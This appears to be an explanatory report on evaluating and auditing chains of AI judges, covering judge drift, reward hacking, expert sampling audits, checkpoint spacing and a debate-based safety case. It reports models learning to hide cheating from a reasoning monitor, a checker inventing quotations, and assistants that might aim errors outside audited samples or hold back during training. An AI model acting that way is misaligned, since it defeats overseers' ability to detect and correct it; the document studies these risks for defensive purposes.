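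| Measure | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on the human-verified set | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Checker's average error, in points out of 4 | 1.64 | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| V | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Judge's accuracy on medical criteria | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Judge's correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

After step 130, the judge's accuracy on the human-verified set kept rising while every other measure in the table got worse. Late in training, the checker had become lenient, giving mediocre evaluations 3s and 4s and sometimes inventing quotations to justify a high score. If all eight evaluations get the same score, training can't use the scores to favor the better ones. Choosing the version with the highest accuracy would have selected step 180, where the judge beat the untrained model on only two of four outside benchmarks.

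The headline gain of 12.9 points overstates the improvement, because it comes from the same 100 prompts that the researchers used to choose the stopping point. On the three outside benchmarks that measure accuracy, the gains were 1.6 to 3.4 points. The late decline was also large in only one of the three models they trained, while accuracy in the other two changed by no more than about 1.5 points between the chosen version and the last one. The 95% interval around the peak value of V, 0.69 to 0.80, includes the value at step 200. However, the choice of step was stable when the researchers repeated it with a third of the prompts left out.

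Keeping the checker fixed did not solve the problem either. With a checker frozen at its starting weights, the judge gained only about two points on the human-verified set, and its accuracy on medical criteria fell to 76% by the end of training. A fixed checker three times the size produced a better judge than the synchronized copy did on two of the four tests reported, but that judge was worse on medical criteria than the untrained model. These results don't show whether it is better to train against a synchronized copy or a stronger, fixed checker.

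### When an old standard stops being useful

A standard may also have to change because the work has improved. If every hospital plan now has a timetable, a criterion that requires one no longer distinguishes good plans from bad. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) builds on this observation. A model called the generator writes yes-or-no criteria aimed at the differences between several responses sampled from the current policy. A second, fixed model applies the criteria to each response, and the resulting scores are used to train the policy. The generator then trains on the improved policy's responses, and the cycle repeats.

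Part of the generator's reward is for criteria that split the responses. If a share *v* of the responses meets a criterion, the reward is proportional to

*v*(1 − *v*),

which is zero when all or none of them meet it and highest when half do. But "has a backup test" and "has no backup test" split a set of plans equally well. The reward is the same for both, although one would train the policy in the wrong direction. The researchers therefore add an anchor, a dataset in which each prompt comes with seven responses already ranked by quality. The generator writes its criteria after seeing only new responses, and earns more if those criteria also put the anchor's responses in the right order.

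The team tested whether updating the judge matters by training the same improved policy with either the previous generator or one updated on that policy's responses. The updated generator led to larger gains on all four writing and conversation benchmarks. Another language model graded those benchmarks, so its λ is unknown, and it may share some of the generator's preferences. Policies trained this way also improved on math, science and coding questions, which is better evidence that the gains are real, but those tests compared the trained policies with the original one, not the updated generator with the old one.

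In the published comparison, leaving out the anchor reduced the generator's average accuracy only from 58.1% to 56.9%, but the comparison covered just one stretch of generator training. If each round added a small error in direction, the anchor would matter more over many rounds, which the experiment was too short to test. An anchor also keeps whatever biases its rankings started with.

A new judge also changes what the policy learns to exploit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes this as co-adaptation. In one experiment the survey reviews, a monitor that read a model's written reasoning was good at catching the model cheating on coding tasks. When researchers made the monitor part of the training signal, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. The survey also cites a study in which repeatedly updating the reward model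 reduced overoptimization, but only with some update methods.

### People's standards move too

Human evaluators' standards can drift as they grade. In the study described in the opening section, evaluators increasingly rewarded answers for seeming informative overall. If the hospital manager does the same, her scores will rise as the plans get longer, and the next reward model will learn the looser standard as if it were her considered view.

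People can also improve their standards by grading. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* graded 114 studies of self-improving AI systems on the evidence they reported. A pilot on 14 studies showed that a rule about keeping test tasks separate from development also had to cover choosing which version of a system to keep, and the paper revised the rule before grading the rest. An AI assistant then made the first full set of gradings, and a person who had not seen them graded 30 of the studies again. That person was stricter than the assistant about separate test tasks and more willing to recognize some other kinds of evidence.

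The disagreements led the team to rewrite several rules and regrade every study on the rules that had changed. They calculated agreement only from gradings made before the rewrite, so the new rules could not inflate it. A third reader, who did not know which grading was whose, settled 177 disagreements and sided with the person in 174. The team was grading research papers, but like evaluators of AI outputs, they could not write an adequate standard until they had applied it to real cases. Regrading kept the results comparable.

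Human scores can rise even if people's standards stay the same. Earlier research that Zhou cites found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who grade them, which would raise scores. The hospital could separate the two explanations by mixing some unlabeled first-generation plans in with the new ones. If the manager scores an old plan higher than she did originally, her standard has probably moved, although she may just be inconsistent. Regrading a few plans days after she first graded them would show how much of the difference is inconsistency.

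### Telling a better standard from a worse one

Where a question has a right answer, a new judge is better than the old one if it is right more often when the two disagree. Cases where they agree cannot affect the comparison. Suppose two judges give yes-or-no verdicts and disagree on a share *d* of cases, and the new judge is right in a share *r* of those. The new judge's accuracy then differs from the old one's by

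*d*(2*r* − 1).

If the old and new judges disagree on 10% of cases and the new one is right in 70% of those, it is four percentage points more accurate than the old one overall. If it is right in only 30%, it is four points less accurate. To measure this difference, an outside expert would have to settle only the disagreements, and about 50 of them are usually enough to tell 70% from 50%. Finding mistakes that both judges make would also require expert checks on verdicts where they agree.

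Developers can make this kind of test a condition for replacing a judge. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* cites a system by Iacob and others in which a fixed external reference controls each change of evaluator. Comparing each judge only with its predecessor would be a much weaker test. If each new judge differed from the previous one on 2% of verdicts, the tenth replacement could differ from the original on up to 20%.

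A fixed reference lets developers compare the judges, but not the work those judges graded. If the first judge scored the first plans and the fifth judge scored the latest ones, the hospital still needs one judge to score both sets before it can claim that the plans improved. The reference can also become outdated. In the RECURSE experiment, accuracy on the human-verified set was still rising after the judge had become worse on other kinds of work. Developers could add new cases from each generation and report results on old and new cases separately to show when the old ones stop being informative.

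Even without reference answers, the pattern of changes can help show whether a judge has improved. A judge that accepts more of everything, including old work it used to reject, has probably become more lenient. If its scores also bunch together, as the late checker's did, it is losing its ability to tell good work from bad. A change is more likely to be an improvement if the judge can identify the flaw it now penalizes and people find that flaw when they check the old work.

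For values, no reference can settle which standard is better, because the judge is supposed to follow the person's own view. Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge that their classification takes a system's objective as given and does not ask whether it is still the right one. If later reward models put less weight on how long nurses go without patient records, the manager may have decided that she cares more about cost, or the change may have happened without anyone deciding on it. The hospital can show her pairs of plans that the old and new models rank differently, without telling her which model ranked which plan higher, and ask her to choose. If she sides with the old model, the chain has lost part of her standard. If she sides with the new one, her views may really have changed, but she should also be able to give a reason that did not come from the assistant.

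## Whether expert checks on a sample of judgments can hold a chain to its standard

Experts can check a sample of the judgments in a chain of evaluators, though checking all of them would make the chain unnecessary. Under this proposal, experts who took no part in the evaluation draw judgments at random, work out the right answers without the chain's own assistants, and compare them with the chain's answers. The chain continues unless they find too many errors, in which case the developers correct the scores, retrain the evaluators, or stop the chain until they find the cause. In the hospital example, an engineer could draw 300 of the assistants' verdicts on whether a backup would work and try to restore some records in each case. These tests would provide facts that no monitor could find in the chain's own record.

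*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a strict stopping rule for AI companies. Auditors pick a piece of research, however much of it AI produced, and question the people responsible for it, who must explain the work without asking an AI system for answers. If they can't, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until they have closed the gap in their understanding. Repeated failures suspend the team's right to release anything. The audits test whether people understand the work, not whether it is right. The paper's evidence is that people comment less per line of code in open-source AI projects as the volume of code grows, which doesn't show how well the audits would work.

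### How much a clean sample proves

If a share *e* of judgments is wrong, *m* random checks find at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *e*)ᵐ.

Bodkin and colleagues use this formula to set a budget for audits. If a quarter of a company's research projects would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90.

If 1% of judgments were wrong, 300 checks would find no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 checks without an error rule out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, and in general *m* checks without an error rule out rates above roughly 3/*m*. The size of the chain hardly matters, so 300 checks are as informative for ten million judgments as for a hundred thousand.

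Random checks can easily miss rare errors. If one case in a million contains an error, 10,000 random checks will find none about 99% of the time. Ruling out an error rate that low takes about three million checks that find no errors.

Developers also have to decide how many errors should stop the chain. If a single error in 300 checks stops it, a chain that is wrong 1% of the time passes only 5% of audits, but a good chain that is wrong 0.1% of the time fails 26% of them. With 1,000 checks and up to four errors allowed, the bad chain passes about 3% of audits and the good one fails only 0.4%. Developers should set the limit before they see the results, because a company with a release date will be tempted to dismiss a fifth error as an exception.

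### How far apart checkpoints can be

A random sample measures how often a chain goes wrong, but the errors outside the sample stay in place. At a checkpoint, someone examines the whole state of a task and repairs it before the work continues. Li and colleagues derive how far apart checkpoints can be. They divide a task into units, such as one cycle in which a coding agent edits a program, tests it and tries again. If each unit is correct with probability at least *p*, given that all the earlier ones were, then *L* units in a row are all correct with probability at least *p*ᴸ. The developer chooses a target τ for that probability, and the longest stretch between checkpoints, L*, is the largest whole number *L* for which

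*p*ᴸ ≥ τ.

With *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, L* is 13 units, because 0.95¹³ is about 0.513 and 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.488. Raising *p* to 0.99 increases L* to 68 units. Raising τ to 0.9 while keeping *p* at 0.95 reduces it to two.

A task of 100 units then needs eight checkpoints, counting one at the end. Suppose each checkpoint repairs a faulty state 99% of the time. Each stretch ends in a correct state with probability at least

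0.513 + 0.487 × 0.99 ≈ 0.995,

and the risk that at least one of the eight checkpoints leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%. If checkpoints repair only 90% of faulty states, that limit rises to 33%.

This calculation doesn't require errors to be independent, but it does require that the rates hold after any history of earlier successes, that the task starts in a correct state, and that checkpoints never spoil correct work. A unit also counts as correct only if it did no irreversible damage. Li and colleagues say that developers have to measure both rates in each deployment. Experts can estimate *p* from a random sample. If they check 300 units that began from a correct state and find no errors, they can take *p* as at least 0.99 with 95% confidence.

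The model does not show that frequent checkpoints are better. Under the same assumptions, a single check after all 100 units limits the risk of a wrong result to 1.0%, while a check after every unit limits the risk of any failed checkpoint to 4.9%. Li and colleagues warn against ranking the schedules by these limits, because work can fail a checkpoint and still reach a correct result. The figures also assume that a repair is as easy after 100 units as after one. If a single final check could repair only 80% of faulty states, its limit would be 20%. The argument for intermediate checkpoints therefore depends on errors becoming harder to find or undo as work builds on them, which developers would have to measure.

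### Correcting a model's scores with a few expert verdicts

Experts can also use their sample to correct an average that a model computed from many more cases. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) take the model's average over the cases only it has judged and subtract its average error on the cases experts have also judged.

Suppose an AI judge approves 90% of 10,000 hospital plans, and experts check another 400 plans from the same source. The judge approves 360 of the 400. The experts reject 16 of those and approve four that the judge rejected, so they approve 348 in all. The judge approves 12 more of the 400 plans than the experts do, a difference of three percentage points, so the corrected approval rate for the 10,000 plans is 87%.

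The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*D*/*n* + *F*/*N*),

where *n* is the number of plans the experts checked and *N* the number that only the judge scored. *F* is the variance of the judge's verdicts, and *D* is the variance of the difference between judge and expert. Here *D* is about 0.049 and *F* is 0.09, so the margin is 2.2 points. The 400 expert verdicts by themselves would give a margin of 3.3 points, and the hospital would need about 860 of them to match the combined estimate.

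The gain depends on an accurate judge. If the judge had disagreed with the experts on 100 of the 400 plans, the margin would have been about 4.9 points, wider than if the judge had been ignored. *PPI++* (2023) refines the method to choose automatically how much to rely on the model. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many expert labels a study needs, and warns that planners who count a model's predictions as expert labels will choose too small a sample.

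In its basic form, the method assumes that the experts' cases come from the same source as the rest and that the judge wasn't trained on them. The correction can be wrong if the experts pick plans that look interesting, or if the developers train the judge on the 400 verdicts and then reuse those verdicts for the correction. If the experts check fresh cases each time, the method makes scores comparable across generations with different judges, as long as the experts' standard doesn't change.

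But the method corrects an average, not individual verdicts. The hospital learns that about 87% of its plans are acceptable, but not which of the approved ones are unacceptable. A policy that trains on the judge's separate scores will still learn to exploit the kinds of plan that the judge overrates. The hospital could estimate the judge's error separately for long and short plans, for example, but each group needs its own expert sample.

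### Using the same test set again

Expert verdicts are expensive, so developers want to reuse them, but each reuse weakens the test. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, study systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that score better on a fixed test set. They call it a false promotion when the system keeps a change that brings no real improvement. Standard statistical corrections can account for chance when comparing many candidates over many rounds, but they assume the candidates were designed without using the test set. In these systems, each new candidate responds to earlier results on that set.

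The REUSE framework shows the system which candidate won, if any, but no scores, so the test set can influence later candidates only through the record of past decisions. In round ten, with eight candidates per round and two earlier promotions, there are 36 ways to place those promotions among the nine earlier rounds and 64 ways to choose the winners, which makes 2,304 possible records. REUSE requires evidence strong enough to account for all of them. If developers accept a 5% risk of any false promotion in the whole run, the risk allowed for each comparison in that round is only about two in a billion.

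This makes small improvements hard to confirm. If the old and new systems differ on 10% of tasks, a candidate in that round needs a true improvement of about two percentage points to pass reliably with 10,000 test tasks, or about 4.5 points with 2,000. The improvement needed keeps growing in later rounds.

Sun and colleagues tested the framework on a program that classifies forest cover. A language model with 7 billion parameters proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds, and the researchers ran each method 30 times at each of two test-set sizes. They measured true improvement on 50,000 separate examples. Up to 20.7% of the promotions made by existing methods were false, while none of REUSE's were. REUSE made only about 270 promotions, so its true rate of false promotions could be as high as about 1%.

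Preventing false promotions hardly changed final performance. With 2,000 test tasks, always keeping the best-scoring candidate led to 75 false promotions but still improved performance by 7.04 points, compared with 7.02 for REUSE. A simpler statistical correction also avoided false promotions, but improved performance by only 2.35 points. The falsely promoted changes in this experiment were mostly useless and did little harm. They would matter more in a chain of evaluators, where a useless change to a judge could also pass a bias on to the next generation.

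A fresh test at the end keeps the final grade independent, but it can't prevent earlier mistakes. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (*The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?*, 2026) let AI agents query a sealed scoring program as often as they liked while building models for analyzing satellite images, then graded each final model once on data that no agent had touched.

Reusing expert-checked cases may do less damage than theory allows. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* cites studies of ImageNet and Kaggle, two long-running sources of machine learning benchmarks, that found less overfitting than the worst case predicts. But automated systems can try far more candidates than people do, so these findings offer limited reassurance. A cautious developer would report only pass or fail to the training process and replace any expert-checked cases that the judge has trained on.

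### Leaves, middle levels and final verdicts

Experts can check the simplest judgments at the bottom of a tree (its leaves), the judgments that combine them, or the final verdict. Leaves are usually the easiest to judge, but many conclusions need a very low error rate among them. Suppose a verdict depends on 100 leaves and any mistake among them makes it wrong. To show that at most 5% of verdicts are wrong, experts have to show that at most about 0.05% of leaves are wrong, which takes about 6,000 checks with no errors found. Checking about 60 final verdicts and finding no errors would show the same thing.

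If experts can verify a verdict only by redoing all 100 of its leaves, checking 60 verdicts takes 6,000 leaf checks. Redoing whole trees is a better use of that work than checking 6,000 separately sampled leaves, because it also reveals mistakes in how the leaves fit together. Sampling separate leaves makes more sense when conclusions can hold despite several errors, or when experts can't judge anything larger than a leaf.

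Correct leaves can support a wrong conclusion. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, warn that a debater might define one term differently in different subclaims. One part of a hospital plan might call a backup "tested" because the file exists, and another part because someone has restored records from it. Each claim is true under its own definition, and a judge who sees only single leaves won't notice the switch. Some debate rules penalize such inconsistency, but the rules of prover-estimator debate do not. Li and colleagues likewise say that checks on components can't replace checks on the whole system.

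Checking the middle levels is a compromise. Experts there can ask whether a judgment follows from the material the evaluator received, and whether it is true given the original evidence. If 2% of judgments fail the first test and 12% fail the second, most of the errors came from lower levels, and the developers should work on those. Experts who apply only the first test will miss errors from lower levels, as did the people who judged the book summaries against lower-level summaries.

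The best way to divide expert checks among the levels depends on what the experts can judge. A reasonable plan would have them check some judgments at every level and redo a few whole trees, to see whether the errors measured at the lower levels account for the errors at the top.

### Experts who cannot judge or do not agree

Experts may find the sampled subtasks too hard to judge. If they notice only half of the errors, 300 clean checks rule out error rates above 2%, not 1%. Developers can estimate the share that experts notice by planting known errors, though real errors may be harder to spot. Li and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. People checking AI output sometimes turned correct answers into wrong ones.

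Experts who check a few hundred cases have advantages over evaluators who must handle millions. They can spend a week on one judgment, run an experiment or wait to see what happens. If they still can't settle a case, they should count it separately, because dropping it would limit the audit to the cases they could settle. If experts can't judge 20% of their sample and find no errors in the rest, the true error rate could still be as high as about 20%.

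Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by human judges to cancel out in training, so they worry only about consistent ones. They suggest measuring human judgment in fields such as mathematics, where the right answers are known, but caution that the results may not apply to other fields. They expect that establishing the reliability of human input will be one of the hardest parts of their argument.

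Experts may also disagree. If two qualified experts give different verdicts on 10% of cases, no sample size can show that a chain is wrong only 1% of the time, because the experts' standard isn't that precise. Two experts could judge each sampled case separately, with a third settling their differences, and the developers could report the error rate under both the strictest and the most lenient readings of the standard. If the chain passes under only one reading, the dispute is about the standard, and the person or institution that owns it has to decide which reading applies.

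Bodkin and colleagues let disputes go to a review board on appeal. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that the team can't study up and pass a second time. Restrictions from a failed audit stay in force during the appeal. This protects the public from delaying tactics, but a mistaken auditor can hold up a release until the board decides.

### Errors that avoid the sample

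Expert checks work best when a misaligned assistant can't predict them. If the experts draw their sample at random after the assistant has finished, it can't know in advance which judgments they will examine.

Random checks can also make misbehavior unprofitable. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, adapt an economic model of crime to AI training. Suppose misbehavior brings a gain *G*, an audit happens with probability *a*, and being caught costs *P* compared with passing. The model then discourages misbehavior only if

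*aP* > *G*.

If experts audit 20% of answers, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain, and if they audit 1%, more than 100 times. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean a training signal that makes a behavior more or less likely, and they don't claim that a model does this calculation.

Harsher penalties can fail to improve a model's behavior if the auditor is also a model in training. Suppose the auditor earns 5 points for catching misbehavior, loses 1 for each audit and loses another 1 for a false alarm. Auditing and not auditing then earn it the same expected reward when the other model behaves well two thirds of the time, however harsh that model's penalty is. Doubling the penalty only halves the audit rate at which the other model does equally well by behaving or misbehaving. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards during training, and report up to 52%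 fewer hallucinations on programming tasks. Auditing a fixed random share of cases avoids the problem more simply, because the amount of checking doesn't depend on the auditor's expected reward.

If a harmful error appears once in a million cases, 10,000 checks will probably not lead to a penalty for it. The experts can improve their chances by checking dangerous kinds of cases more often. If all such errors fall in a known category that makes up one case in a thousand, the error rate there is one in a thousand, and 3,000 checks within the category have a 95% chance of finding one. But an assistant with a hidden aim might make its errors in a category that nobody thought to list.

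For the same reason, it is risky to use signals from the chain itself to choose which judgments experts check. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) develops a rule for deciding, one output at a time, whether to accept it or call an expert. The rule aims to call experts as rarely as possible while keeping the share of errors that go unaudited below a chosen limit. It uses a confidence score, which can be any signal of how trustworthy an output is. This suits honest mistakes, which often come with some sign of doubt, but a deliberate error may score as high as a correct answer. Experts should therefore draw part of the sample purely at random. Bodkin and colleagues also recommend this, but so that auditors can track trends.

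### When one failure is too many

Whether sampling is enough depends on how much damage a single error can do. In a 2025 paper, Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In their setting, an AI company uses an AI agent for research. The agent works in an offline data center for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a document like a research paper. The developers then reset the data center. They use debate to train the agent to be honest, and they continue training it during use.

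The argument has four main claims. The first is that training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible, and the second is that an agent that plays this well is wrong in only a small share of cases. The third is that continued training keeps the error rate below a limit ε, and the fourth is that an agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome. To support the fourth claim, the developers estimate *Z*, the smallest number of bad actions that could sabotage the research, and show that the agent is very unlikely to take that many in one period.

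Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a period, ε is 0.1%, and sabotage requires 50 bad actions. The agent then takes at most ten bad actions per period on average. Experts could test that error rate with about 3,000 checks that find no errors. But an average of ten also allows 50 bad actions in one period out of five and none in the others. The argument therefore requires both a low average and evidence that errors don't cluster within a period. Resetting the data center makes it harder for the agent to coordinate across periods, but it doesn't reduce clustering within one.

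Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes when the worst loss from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Retraining can then correct a problem before it becomes serious. They consider their argument weak with current techniques, partly because nobody knows how to guarantee that a model isn't holding back during training.

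In a high-stakes setting, one bad action is enough to cause serious damage. At an error rate of 0.1%, at least one of the 10,000 actions is almost certain to be bad. To keep the chance of any bad action below 1%, the error rate would have to be about one in a million. To confirm that rate, experts would have to check about three million actions without finding an error, which is every action from 300 periods of 10,000. Continued training doesn't help either, because it would start only after the damage was done.

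Buhl and colleagues hope to extend their approach by having the debaters judge candidate actions before the agent takes any. Li and colleagues similarly place checks before serious irreversible actions and call for automatic safeguards where events move too fast for people. The hospital could check a sample of its plans to catch poor timetables, because it can revise a timetable after a bad week. But an engineer would have to restore the new copy before every deletion of the old patient records, not just a sample.
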